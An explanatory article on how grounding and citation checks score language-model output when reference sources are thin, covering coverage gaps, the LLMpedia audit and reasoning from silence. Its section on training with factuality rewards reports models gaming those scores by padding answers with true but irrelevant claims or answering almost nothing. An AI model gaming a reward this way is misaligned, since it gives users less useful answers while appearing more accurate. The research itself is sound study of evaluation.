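# Checking claims against sources when the sources are thin or missing

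## How a check against sources works and where the sources can fail

Some of what language models write is false. One common way to find the false parts is to compare the text with documents that people trust, such as Wikipedia, a news archive or the pages that a web search returns. A grounding check automates this comparison. It splits the text into single claims, searches the documents (the reference corpus) for evidence on each claim, and has a model (the verifier) decide whether the evidence supports it. Researchers use the results to compare language models and to find their errors.

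The result of a check depends on the text and on the reference corpus's coverage, which is how much of the truth about the subject the corpus records. Coverage is usually good enough to ignore for a famous person or a large country, but it can determine the whole result for a charity that opened three months ago.

In an invented example, a health care charity opened in September 2026, and three documents mention it: its own website, its entry in an official register and one report in a local newspaper. When someone asks a language model about the charity, the model writes: "Joan Pettifer set up the charity in 2023. It has treated 400 patients and holds a national grant." The founder's name is on the website. The register gives the founding year as 2026, and neither of the other documents gives a year. The figure of 400 patients appears only on the website. No document mentions a grant.

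### From a text to a score

The check begins by splitting the two sentences into four claims, about the founder, the year, the patients and the grant. Splitting matters because a sentence is often only partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced *FActScore*, a method for scoring biographies that models write. They counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A language model usually does the splitting and makes some mistakes. When human annotators revised the model's output for FActScore, they divided 18% of the claims further and merged 34%.

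The score depends on how finely the text is split. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe an earlier splitter that turned a remark about one Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", each of which counted separately. Their own splitter keeps only claims that evidence could plausibly settle. It also uses the neighbouring sentences, so that "it has treated 400 patients" becomes a claim that includes the charity's name, which a search would need to find evidence for it.

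The next step is retrieval, in which the system picks a set number of documents from a corpus that are most relevant to the claim (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*). Methods differ in which corpus they use and how they search it. FActScore uses a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2023, cuts each page into short passages and takes five from the page of the person in question. VeriScore searches Google for the claim itself and keeps only the titles and snippets of up to ten results, so its verifier never sees a full page. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) checked samples from about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory. They searched only for the name of each article's subject, so that the article's wording could not influence the search in favour of evidence that agreed with it.

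The verifier then reads the claim with the retrieved passages and gives one of three verdicts: "supported" if the evidence states the claim, "refuted" if the evidence contradicts it, and "insufficient" if the evidence does not show whether it is true. Song and colleagues check each part of a claim separately. They count the claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part, and as refuted if the evidence contradicts any part. If the search results disagree about a part, the verdict is insufficient.

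If the search finds all three documents about the charity, the check labels the claims about the founder and the 400 patients as supported, the year as refuted and the grant as insufficient. The only evidence for the 400 patients is the charity's own statement, but the "supported" label doesn't distinguish this from corroboration, which is support from at least two sources that are independent of each other.

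The last step is to compute a score from the verdicts. Let *N* be the number of claims in a text, with *s* supported, *r* refuted and *u* insufficient. FActScore is the average of *s/N* over all the texts that a model agreed to write. For the charity text, *s/N* is 2/4, or 50%. Saeed and Razniewski report *s/N*, *r/N* and *u/N* separately, along with a precision of *s*/(*s* + *r*), which leaves out the insufficient claims. The charity text's precision is 2/3, or 67%.

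VeriScore adds a penalty for brevity. Its precision *P* is *s/N*, its recall *R* is *s/K*, capped at 1, and the final score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Here *K* is the median number of claims in responses of the same type (a different *K* from the one in retrieval). If that median were eight, the charity text would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 25% and a score of 33%. Since *s* appears in both precision and recall, a true claim missing from the sources lowers the score through both.

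These methods grew out of research on fact-checking. In 2018, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues released *FEVER*, a set of 185,445 claims that annotators had written from Wikipedia sentences, often changing the meaning. Systems had to label each claim and return the sentences that justified the label. FActScore applied the idea in 2023 to long texts by language models, using Wikipedia as its only corpus and two labels instead of FEVER's three. In 2024, Wei and colleagues moved from Wikipedia to Google Search with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Facuality Evaluator. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the advantage of a search engine as a balance of accuracy, accessibility and timeliness. VeriScore, also released in 2024, kept the web search and returned to three labels, though Song and colleagues merged two of them, contradicted and inconclusive, before computing scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026)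 runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Checking a citation instead

Many systems now write reports with links to their sources. This allows an attribution check, in which the checker doesn't need to search a corpus but opens the cited page to see whether it states the same thing as the report.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a citation checker that works in three stages. First, a parser, which needs no language model, pairs each sentence with its link. The system then fetches the linked page. Finally, it tests whether the page opens, whether it covers the same topic and whether it contains the specific facts in the sentence. The researchers ran it on reports that 14 models wrote to answer 130 research questions. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 93.7% led to a relevant page, but only 47.7% of the citations led to a page containing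 the specific facts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score on that last test, at 76.8%.

A citation fails the test if the page contradicts the sentence or lacks the fact, so the low figures do not mean that half of the statements were false. The pairing rule may also lower the figures, because it treats a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, even if the model used it for only some of them.

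*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) ran both kinds of check on the same reports. It compared each cited statement with the linked page. For statements without a link, two models with web access gave three verdicts each, and the majority decided. In reports by OpenAI's Deep Research, 78.87% of the cited statements matched their source, and 95.83% of the uncited ones were judged correct. These rates measure different things, so they don't show that the uncited statements were more reliable. A cited statement that is true but missing from the linked page fails an attribution check, though it would pass a check of whether it is true. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs the two checks in sequence, opening the cited pages first and making a limited further search if they are not enough.

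If the model had cited the charity's website for its claim about the grant, an attribution check would mark the citation as a failure. A grounding check returns "insufficient" for the same claim, but neither result shows that there is no grant.

### Three ways for evidence to be absent

The verdict "insufficient" means that the retrieved evidence did not settle the claim, but it does not show which of three possible reasons applies. The fact may not appear in any document, the document containing it may be missing from the reference corpus, or the search may have failed to return a document that is in the corpus.

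Engineers tend to make only one distinction here. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), a set of lessons from case studies, separates questions that the available documents cannot answer from questions whose answer is in the documents but ranks too low to reach the model. That is enough for repairing a search system. For judging whether a claim is true, it helps to divide the first group into questions answered by a document outside the corpus and questions that no existing document answers, since a larger corpus can only help with the former.

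Missed evidence is common even where coverage is good. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 errors made by their own system and found that in 58% of them the search had returned no correct evidence. Min and colleagues looked at 30 mistakes by one of their verifiers, and in 70% the retrieved passages contained nothing that directly supported or contradicted the claim. Both systems are old, but the problem persists. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with ones that human annotators had marked as relevant, the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 verifiers rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across four datasets. Newer agents, which search repeatedly and open documents as they go, can also lose evidence. *AtlasNav* (2026) tracks them on a benchmark whose corpus contains all the required evidence, and the share they find shrinks at each stage, from search results to opened pages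 to the decisive passage.

Better searching, however, can't find what the corpus lacks. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, notes that no search can retrieve a statute missing from the index. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) shows a similar limit for questions that need facts from several passages. When the system had missed a passage, retrieving again with a better ranking raised accuracy by 25.3%. When it already had the expected passage but that passage lacked the needed fact, retrieving again lowered accuracy by 0.5%. In the latter cases, the words of the answer often appeared elsewhere in the corpus, but no passage stated the fact.

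How much evidence lies outside the corpus depends heavily on the subject. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including the publication of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which was on Google Books. Ten percent is modest, but the sample is tiny, and everyone in the study had a Wikipedia page. When Saeed and Razniewski let a model choose its own subjects, they found pages for only 567 of 1,000. By contrast, *FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference on one set of 38 topics. The number of supported claims with each source correlated at 0.93, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. An encyclopedia seems to be a fair substitute for the web on the subjects that encyclopedias usually cover.

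It is hardest to establish that evidence was never written. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected websites and found usable evidence for 311 of the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page. Perhaps nobody has written anything reliable about the other 122, or perhaps the right page is on a site outside the list. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) explains that, in a fixed corpus, recovering a passage proves that the search could reach it, but failing to recover it proves nothing.

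The charity example shows how much the cause matters. The first column of verdicts in the table comes from the check above. In the second column, the register is in the corpus but the search misses it. In the third, the corpus is Wikipedia, which has no page on the charity.

| Claim | All three documents found | Register missed | Wikipedia only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joan Pettifer is the founder | supported | supported | insufficient |
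| The founding year is 2023 | refuted | insufficient | insufficient |
| 400 patients treated | supported | supported | insufficient |
| National grant | insufficient | insufficient | insufficient |
| Supported, share of all claims | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Precision, *s*/(*s* + *r*) | 67% | 100% | undefined |

If the check misses the register, the false year drops out of the precision figure, which rises to 100% even though the text has not changed. With Wikipedia alone, the true claim about the founder gets the same verdict as the false claim about the year. Published studies mostly avoid the case in that last column. Min and colleagues sampled only people with Wikipedia pages, and Saeed and Razniewski leave subjects without a page out of their Wikipedia accuracy figures. Someone checking a text about this charity can't choose a different subject or leave this one out.

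The grant stays the same in every column. A ministry may have awarded it last week without announcing it, or the model may have made it up.

These gaps are clearest in three situations. In low-resource languages, those with little digital text, the main problem is evidence outside the corpus. Local people and institutions have often recorded the fact, but in print, in another language or on sites that the corpus leaves out. Missed evidence adds to the problem when the claim and the document are in different languages. A comparison in LLMpedia gives only a hint of this pattern, because it compares topics rather than languages. Wikipedia had pages for 83.0% of the subjects that the model DeepSeek chose on the US civil rights movement, and for 70.3% of those it chose on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Even among subjects with a page, the share of insufficient verdicts was higher for the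 colonial topic, at 24.8% against 17.4%.

When an event is new, little has been written about it. Reports follow within hours or days, but a check can't use them until they are added to the corpus. A fixed copy such as FActScore's is never updated to include them.

Claims about new organisations are also hard to check mainly because nobody has written the evidence down yet, at least when the corpus includes more than an encyclopedia. Waiting is less likely to help than it is with an earthquake, because reporters cover earthquakes, while a small charity may go for years with little on record except what it publishes about itself. A wider search would find the charity's website, its register entry and the newspaper report, but the question of the grant would stay open until somebody wrote about it.

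## Unsupported is not the same as false

The check labeled the claim about the charity's grant "insufficient" whichever documents it found. Anyone turning verdicts into a score still has to decide how to count such a claim. If the only labels are "supported" and "not supported", the grant claim gets the same label as the wrong founding year. Adding "insufficient" as a third label distinguishes them.

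The distinction between unsupported and false claims is older than the current methods. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) divides hallucinations in machine-written summaries into those that garble the source document and those that add information it doesn't contain. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) then found that many of these hallucinations were true, and that some could give readers useful background.

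Two labels are still common, as in FActScore and VeriScore's final score. *HalluLens* counts a claim that the sources can't verify as a hallucination. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that a true claim therefore gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it.

Hand checks show that this happens often. In *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023), 22% of the statements that an automatic check had marked as incorrect were true, while only 4.1% of those marked as correct were wrong. Amatya and colleagues found a similar imbalance in VeriScore. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts, and where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A "not supported" verdict is therefore much weaker evidence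 that a claim is false than a "supported" verdict is that a claim is true.

### Ten claims and four measures

The schemes can give very different results for the same article. On the website of LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory, Saeed and Razniewski display the verdicts on ten claims from an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society. Wikipedia supported four of the claims and neither supported nor refuted the other six. Evidence from other websites supported five of those six.

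Saeed and Razniewski use four measures: precision, which is *s*/(*s* + *r*), and the true, false and unverifiable rates, which are *s/N*, *r/N* and *u/N*. "Supported share" and "refuted share" are safer names for *s/N* and *r/N*, because a true claim adds to *s/N* only if the sources record it. The supported share is also the two-label score. The last row of the table is an invented variant in which one of the four supported claims instead gives a wrong date, which Wikipedia contradicts.

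| The ten claims, checked against | *s* / *r* / *u* | Supported share | Refuted share | Insufficient share | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 4 / 0 / 6 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Wikipedia and other websites | 9 / 0 / 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Wikipedia, with one wrong date | 3 / 1 / 6 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% |

The first two rows describe the same text. With two labels, it looks mostly wrong or mostly right depending on the corpus, while its precision is 100% in both rows. But the precision in the first row is calculated from only four of the ten claims, so it would still be 100% if gpt-5-mini had made up the other six.

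### The LLMpedia audit

The largest set of three-label results comes from the study behind that website. Saeed and Razniewski had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write an encyclopedia without looking anything up. The model began with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush. Filters removed generic terms and duplicates from each article's links, and the remaining links became the subjects of new articles. The model wrote 1,008,947 articles in all, and the researchers drew 1,000 at random for the audit. Another small model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each and then acted as the verifier.

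In the articles on the 567 subjects with a Wikipedia page, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and neither supported nor refuted 30.5%. Precision, the share of supported claims among those either supported or refuted, was 97.1%. This differs from the 98.3% that 68.4/69.6 would give because all these figures are averages over articles. Saeed and Razniewski stress that the supported share is more than 21 percentage points below models' scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam.

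They also drew samples by distance from the first article, counted in links.

| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
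| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The supported share falls by 38 points from the top row to the bottom, but the top row covers ten articles, and so at most 100 claims. From the second row to the bottom, the share still falls by almost 29 points. The refuted share is at most 2% in every row.

The researchers used evidence from their selected websites for 311 of the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page. This evidence supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6%, and neither supported nor refuted the other 41.8%.

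To test the verifier, a human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The annotator agreed with 87.9% of the "supported" verdicts, 81.8% of the "refuted" ones and 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones. On 30 verdicts that used web evidence, overall agreement was 84.4%, and agreement was again lowest for "refuted" verdicts, at 70%.

Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the annotator's own totals for the 99 claims were 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. But these totals are inconsistent with the annotator's 81.8% agreement on the 33 "refuted" verdicts, which means accepting 27 of them, more than the total of 24. The balanced sample also obscures how much each mistake matters. Refuted claims are a third of the sample but about 1% of the encyclopedia, so errors among them hardly affect the overall result, while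 errors among the "insufficient" verdicts could affect it a lot. If one of those 33 "insufficient" claims should have been "refuted", the implied refuted share for the encyclopedia would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%.

The annotator also saw only the evidence that the verifier had seen, so the audit tested whether gpt-4.1-nano read that evidence correctly, not whether the claims it left open are true.

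### Coverage or hallucination?

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the gap between exam scores and their audit is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". As the subjects become more obscure, fewer of them have Wikipedia pages and more claims can be neither confirmed nor refuted, while the share refuted stays flat. They infer that more of the model's true statements lack evidence and that it isn't making more false ones.

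The refuted share would stay flat even if the model were inventing more, because this study never counts silence as refutation. Suppose gpt-5-mini writes that a minor Dutch botanist once taught at a school in Leiden. If the model invented the school, Wikipedia's short page on the botanist almost certainly contains nothing that contradicts the claim, so it is labeled "insufficient", as are true claims that the page doesn't record.

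What the verdicts do establish is a range. If every "supported" and "refuted" verdict is correct, the share of claims that are true, *T*, satisfies

*s/N* ≤ *T* ≤ (*s* + *u*)/*N*.

The lower limit applies if all the open claims are false, and the upper limit if they are all true. For the random sample, the range is roughly 68% to 99%. For articles one link from the first article, it is 94% to 98%, and for those six links away, it is 56% to 99%. The lower limits may also be a little too high, because the annotator rejected about 12% of the "supported" verdicts. If the same proportion is wrong throughout, the evidence confirms only about 60% of the claims in the random sample.

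If *h* is the fraction of open claims that are false, the false share is 1.2% + 30.5% × *h*. That is about 4% when *h* is 0.1 and more than 16% when *h* is 0.5. Falsehoods would become more common with distance even if *h* were constant. With *h* at 0.25, the false share would rise from 3% one link away to almost 12% six links away, while the refuted share would stay as flat as it is in the table.

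*T* can't be reliably estimated from the claims that the sources settled, because those claims aren't a random sample of all claims. About 98% of them were supported, but the proportion of all claims that are true may be lower. Sources record prominent facts, and models tend to be most reliable on those because they have seen them often in training. A source also contradicts a false claim only if it contains information incompatible with that claim. A source that gives someone's birth year contradicts a wrong one, but reference works rarely list what people did not do, so they usually don't contradict an invented hobby, award or committee membership.

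Let *T* be the share of claims that are true, *q* the chance that the evidence confirms a true claim, and *p* the chance that it contradicts a false one. The supported share is then *Tq* and the refuted share is (1 − *T*)*p*. If *p* equals *q*, precision is a good estimate of *T*. But if only 85% of the claims are true, *q* must be about 0.80 and *p* about 0.08 to match the published figures. Wikipedia would then confirm four in five of the true claims and contradict one in twelve of the false ones, which doesn't seem far-fetched for incidental details about minor subjects.

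#### Evidence on the open claims

One comparison in the study holds coverage almost constant. Saeed and Razniewski had two other models write encyclopedias from the same starting point, then checked 1,000 subjects that all three models had covered against the same Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of the claims from gpt-5-mini, 85.8% from DeepSeek-V3 and 79.1% from Llama-3.3-70B. The precision figures imply that it neither supported nor refuted roughly 10% of gpt-5-mini's claims and 17% of Llama's. Missing pages can't explain that difference. Llama may have chosen more obscure true details, but Wikipedia also refuted about three times as large a share of its claims as of gpt-5-mini's, so invention seems the more likely explanation.

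Other evidence suggests that unsupported claims are often true. For the page about the annual meeting, other websites supported five of the six open claims. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a collection of 38.4 million short statements from GPT-5.1, a stronger model. People checked 200 of the statements against the web and judged 94.5% true and 2.0% false. An obscure subject is not in itself a sign of invention either. Over a third of the entities in the collection were missing from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, but the checkers could confirm that 90.5% of those missing entities exist.

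Checks of other models have found larger shares of false statements. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar web check on 1,000 statements from GPT-4.1 and found 75.5% true and 19.5% false. In a hand check of 100 statements, 14% were false. Both figures are more than ten times the refuted share in LLMpedia. The comparison is rough because the model, format and labels all differ, but it shows that a low refuted share isn't typical of everything models write from memory. In an earlier check, reported in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), search snippets confirmed 31% of the statements and contradicted 7%, but 61% were only "plausible", which left most of the statements unresolved.

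In the 2026 study, Hu and colleagues hand-checked statements from gpt-5-mini, the model that wrote LLMpedia, while choosing a model for the project, and found 70.5% true. This is a minor result in the study but probably the most relevant one here. The checkers had no description of each statement's subject, which makes ambiguous statements hard to confirm, and GPT-5.1 reached only 83.5% under the same conditions. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) reports that hiding the descriptions lowered GPT-5.1's result by 11 points, to 80%, in another test. If the missing descriptions lowered gpt-5-mini's result by the same amount, the checkers would otherwise have confirmed about 80% of its statements. That is well inside LLMpedia's range, although some of the unconfirmed statements may also be true.

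The open claims are therefore probably a mixture, and "not a hallucination problem" is a stronger conclusion than the data support. Saeed and Razniewski partly concede this in the abstract of a later paper about the website, where they describe the open claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell". They also warn that some of the encyclopedia's subjects may not exist. Yet they repeat in the same paper that the model doesn't make more false statements as it moves away from the first article. Someone could test this by searching individually for a few hundred of the open claims. The closest existing test is a 2023 search by Min and colleagues, who found support for three out of 30 claims, but that sample was small and came from an older model.

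### What each score rewards

When the sources are silent, the verdicts can't separate true claims from inventions, so no score computed from the verdicts can either. But scores differ in how they treat these claims as a group. Suppose a text has eight supported claims, one refuted and one insufficient, and its author adds one more claim. The last column is the share of claims that the evidence does not refute, (*s* + *u*)/*N*.

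| Added claim | Supported share | Precision | Share not refuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.0% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| A truth that the sources record | 81.8% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| A truth that the sources omit | 72.7% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| An invention on which the sources are silent | 72.7% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| A falsehood that the sources contradict | 72.7% | 80.0% | 81.8% |

If claims are labelled only as supported or unsupported, a true claim missing from the corpus lowers a text's score as much as a false one. This penalises texts about poorly documented subjects. If a fraction *a* of a text's claims is true and the corpus records a fraction *c* of those true claims, the supported share is about *a* × *c*. A text about a small charity with 95% of its claims true and 40% coverage scores 38%, while a text about France with only 80% of its claims true and 95% coverage scores 76%. Ranking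 models by this score will favour those that keep to famous subjects, unless every model writes about the same subjects.

Precision avoids that penalty, but an invented claim lowers it only if a source contradicts the claim, which is least likely on subjects where models have the least information. The share of claims not refuted is an even more lenient measure, because every invented claim that no source contradicts raises it.

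### Training on the scores

These differences matter more once developers use the scores for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the higher-rewarded ones more likely. The model can therefore learn bad habits from flaws in the score. *Only Say What You Know* uses two such rewards as baselines, one based on the share of claims that are supported and another that penalises only contradictions.

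Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, worked with the first kind, training Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model. The simplest version of their reward was *s*/(*N* + 1), as counted by VeriScore. Across six benchmarks, it raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 69.7% and cut the average number of unsupported claims per answer from 22.1 to 10.1. But when GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the untrained model, it preferred the new ones only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small bonus for the number of supported claims raised the supported share to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the trained model was adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

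In an early run, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration lawyer, said that it had no details of his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This is a sensible way to get a high supported share, since such facts are easier to find than facts about Wildes. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues replaced the bonus with a reward for answers that a judge model preferred, the preference rate rose to 54.4% and the supported share stayed at 68.1%.

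It is less clear how well these gains hold up. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five training methods, including Meta's, and compared them on the same Llama model. None improved much on the untrained model. Their run of Meta's method used about a tenth of the original training steps, so it is weak evidence about the full version. They did confirm that the method's reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and they found such claims in 36% of the biographies the trained model wrote.

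That doesn't show that training caused the padding, because the untrained model pads too. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's supported share on biographies by 7 points and the trained model's by 4. On a set of general factual questions, it lowered the untrained model's share by 13 points and the trained model's by 15. Another of the five methods had the highest supported share on biographies because it had taught the model to answer so briefly that the average biography contained 0.6 claims.

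The choice of corpus mattered more than the choice of method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of claims counted as supported fell by about 20 points for every method that produced long biographies, and the methods' ranking changed. A developer who trains on such a score is partly training the model to produce claims found in one corpus.

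*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward that penalizes contradictions but not claims that merely lack support. An answer gets 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward reduced the share of unsupported claims in its biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%. The model made fewer claims per biography, 13.6 instead of 30.0, but the number supported by the evidence barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Training the same model on VeriScore reduced the unsupported share only to 51.7%. It also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the contradiction reward.

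This is probably because the model loses the whole reward for a single contradiction, so every doubtful claim is a risk. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested a version with a reward based on the share of claims that the evidence does not contradict (the last column of the table above). The model exploited it by writing correct but less relevant statements, and its helpfulness score fell.

The all-or-nothing reward removed about 16 claims per biography. The published counts can't show how many of these were true, because they come from a two-label check that gives the same label to invented claims and to true claims the sources don't record. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe the change as the removal of uncertain content, which may well be right, but some correct details about little-known people may also have been lost.

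The deterrent also depends on how often the documents contradict an invention. Suppose an answer contains 20 inventions, each with a 10% chance of being contradicted. The answer keeps its reward 12% of the time, and cutting the inventions to five raises this to 59%, which is a strong incentive. If the chance is only 1%, as it might be for an obscure subject, the same cut raises the rate from 82% to 95%, so the model gains little by inventing less.

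The experiment mostly avoided such subjects. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded every training question for which they had retrieved fewer than three documents, because so few are often not enough for a reliable check. A question about the charity, with its three documents, would have just met the minimum.

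## When silence in the sources counts against a claim

None of the three documents about the charity mentions a national grant, but that is little reason to doubt the grant. However, if a model writes that a recent president of France once won an Olympic medal, and none of the long articles about that president mentions one, a reader can reject the claim without finding a page that denies it. In both cases the sources are silent, meaning they neither state nor contradict the claim, and a verifier with three labels returns "insufficient" for both.

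### Two rules for what a database leaves out

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two ways of answering questions from stored facts. Under the open-world assumption, anything the system can neither prove nor disprove from those facts stays unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, the system treats a simple statement as false if it can't prove it. People read an airline's timetable this way. If it lists no flight from Leeds to Lima, they conclude that the airline doesn't fly that route.

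The closed-world assumption can lead to contradictions. If a register records only that either Joan Pettifer or her brother is the charity's treasurer, a system can't prove that Joan is or that her brother is, so it concludes that neither is, which contradicts the register. Reiter showed that this can't happen in a simpler kind of database that excludes such either-or statements, but ordinary documents contain many of them.

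Scores for AI-written text follow either the closed-world or the open-world assumption. FActScore's two labels come close to the first, while LLMpedia's three labels follow the second.

The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) covers an intermediate position in detail. A knowledge base is a database of facts about the world, such as Wikidata. Its editors can leave it open in general but add a completeness assertion to one part, for example that its list of French presidents is complete. The closed-world rule then applies only to that list. A cardinality assertion instead gives a number, for example that a politician has three children. If the knowledge base names all three, a claim about a fourth is false. If it names only two, the absence of another name means little. The survey also argues for storing some negative facts explicitly, such as "Stephen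 Hawking never won a Nobel Prize", since many people would guess that he did.

The same distinction applies to documents. If the ministry publishes a full and current list of its grants, the charity's absence from that list is strong evidence against the grant. The lack of any mention of the grant in the local newspaper is very weak evidence, even though the newspaper has written about the charity.

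### "I would have heard about it by now"

People reason from silence all the time. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg used a common form of words for it as the title of a paper, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. If the claim were true, I would have heard about it by now.
2. I have not heard about it.
3. Therefore the claim is false.

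The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is usually easy to check, so the strength of the argument depends mostly on the first. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a paper on the philosophy of journalism, lists five conditions from Goldberg's work under which this reasoning is reliable enough to give knowledge. In its example, Victoria, who works in Manhattan, overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. The last column of the table applies the conditions to a grounding check.

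| Condition | Victoria's case | A grounding check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source existence | Some newspapers report on wars | The corpus has a source for this kind of fact |
| Reliable coverage | They reliably discover and publish such news | The source records nearly all facts of this kind |
| Sufficient interval | They have had time to report it | The source has had time to publish, and the corpus has its latest pages |
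| Silence | Victoria has seen no report of a war | The retrieved evidence doesn't state the claim |
| Receptivity | Her internet works, so she would see a report | The search would return the page if it existed |

Victoria can dismiss the rumour. The claim about the grant could fail on almost every row, because a ministry might have awarded the money only last week and there may be no local reporter who follows such awards.

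In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) merge the first three conditions into one, which they call epistemic coverage. They consider a source so good that, for a high proportion of claims, a person relying on it has evidence for the claim if and only if the claim is true. With such a source, they argue, lacking good evidence for a claim amounts to having good evidence against it. This is close to a closed-world assumption that allows some exceptions.

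People may not notice that the coverage they rely on is poor. The paper on racial injustice describes Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. He overhears that the police keep stopping Black drivers in a co-worker's neighbourhood for no legitimate reason, and he rejects this because the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. In the example, the claim is true, and he has read nothing about it because of racial injustice. His reasoning has the same form as Victoria's, and it might work well for baseball results in the same newspaper. A grounding check that counted every silence against a claim would repeat Jim's mistake for any group that its corpus covers poorly. Saeed and Razniewski cite evidence that Wikipedia has this problem, leaning towards Western subjects and under-representing the Global South.

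Historians call this reasoning the argument from silence. They traditionally require that a writer would have known of the event and would have mentioned it, but many distrust the argument even then. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, quotes the historian David Henige, who points out that someone must witness an event and record it, and the record must then survive, be found and be understood. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of success, only about a third of events reach the modern reader.

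Archaeologists rely on silence more confidently. In the early 1930s Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell, which scholars generally took to be the biblical city of Ai, and reported no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. This convinced many scholars that the events described in Joshua 7 and 8 hadn't happened. Wallach defends such conclusions by arguing that people who settle in a place leave a lot of durable rubbish, and a careful excavation will probably find some of it.

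### How much a silence is worth

The more surprising the sources' silence would be if the claim were true, the more strongly that silence counts against the claim. Let *s_T* be the chance that the sources are silent if the claim is true, and *s_F* the chance that they are silent if it is false. The values below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

If half of 1,000 claims about a famous subject are true, and *s_T* is 0.05 and *s_F* is 0.60, the sources will be silent on 25 of the true claims and 300 of the false ones. A claim they don't mention therefore has a 25 in 325 chance of being true, or about 8%. For 1,000 claims about the new charity, again half of them true, with *s_T* at 0.90 and *s_F* at 0.95, the sources will be silent on 450 true claims and 475 false ones. A claim they don't mention then has about a 49% chance of being true, barely lower than the 50% chance it had before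 the sources were checked.

The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. With odds defined as the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false,

odds after silence = odds before × *s_T* / *s_F*.

The closed-world assumption is the case where *s_T* is zero, so silence proves the claim false. Strictly, the open-world assumption is only that silence is not proof. This is correct whenever *s_T* is above zero, even for the famous subject, where silence is strong evidence against the claim. People often take the assumption to mean that silence is no evidence at all, but that is true only when *s_T* equals *s_F*.

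Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly argue that textbook examples of the argument from ignorance, which textbooks list as a fallacy, are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. "Nobody has found any side effects" is a poor reason to trust an untested drug, but a fairly good one after several large trials.

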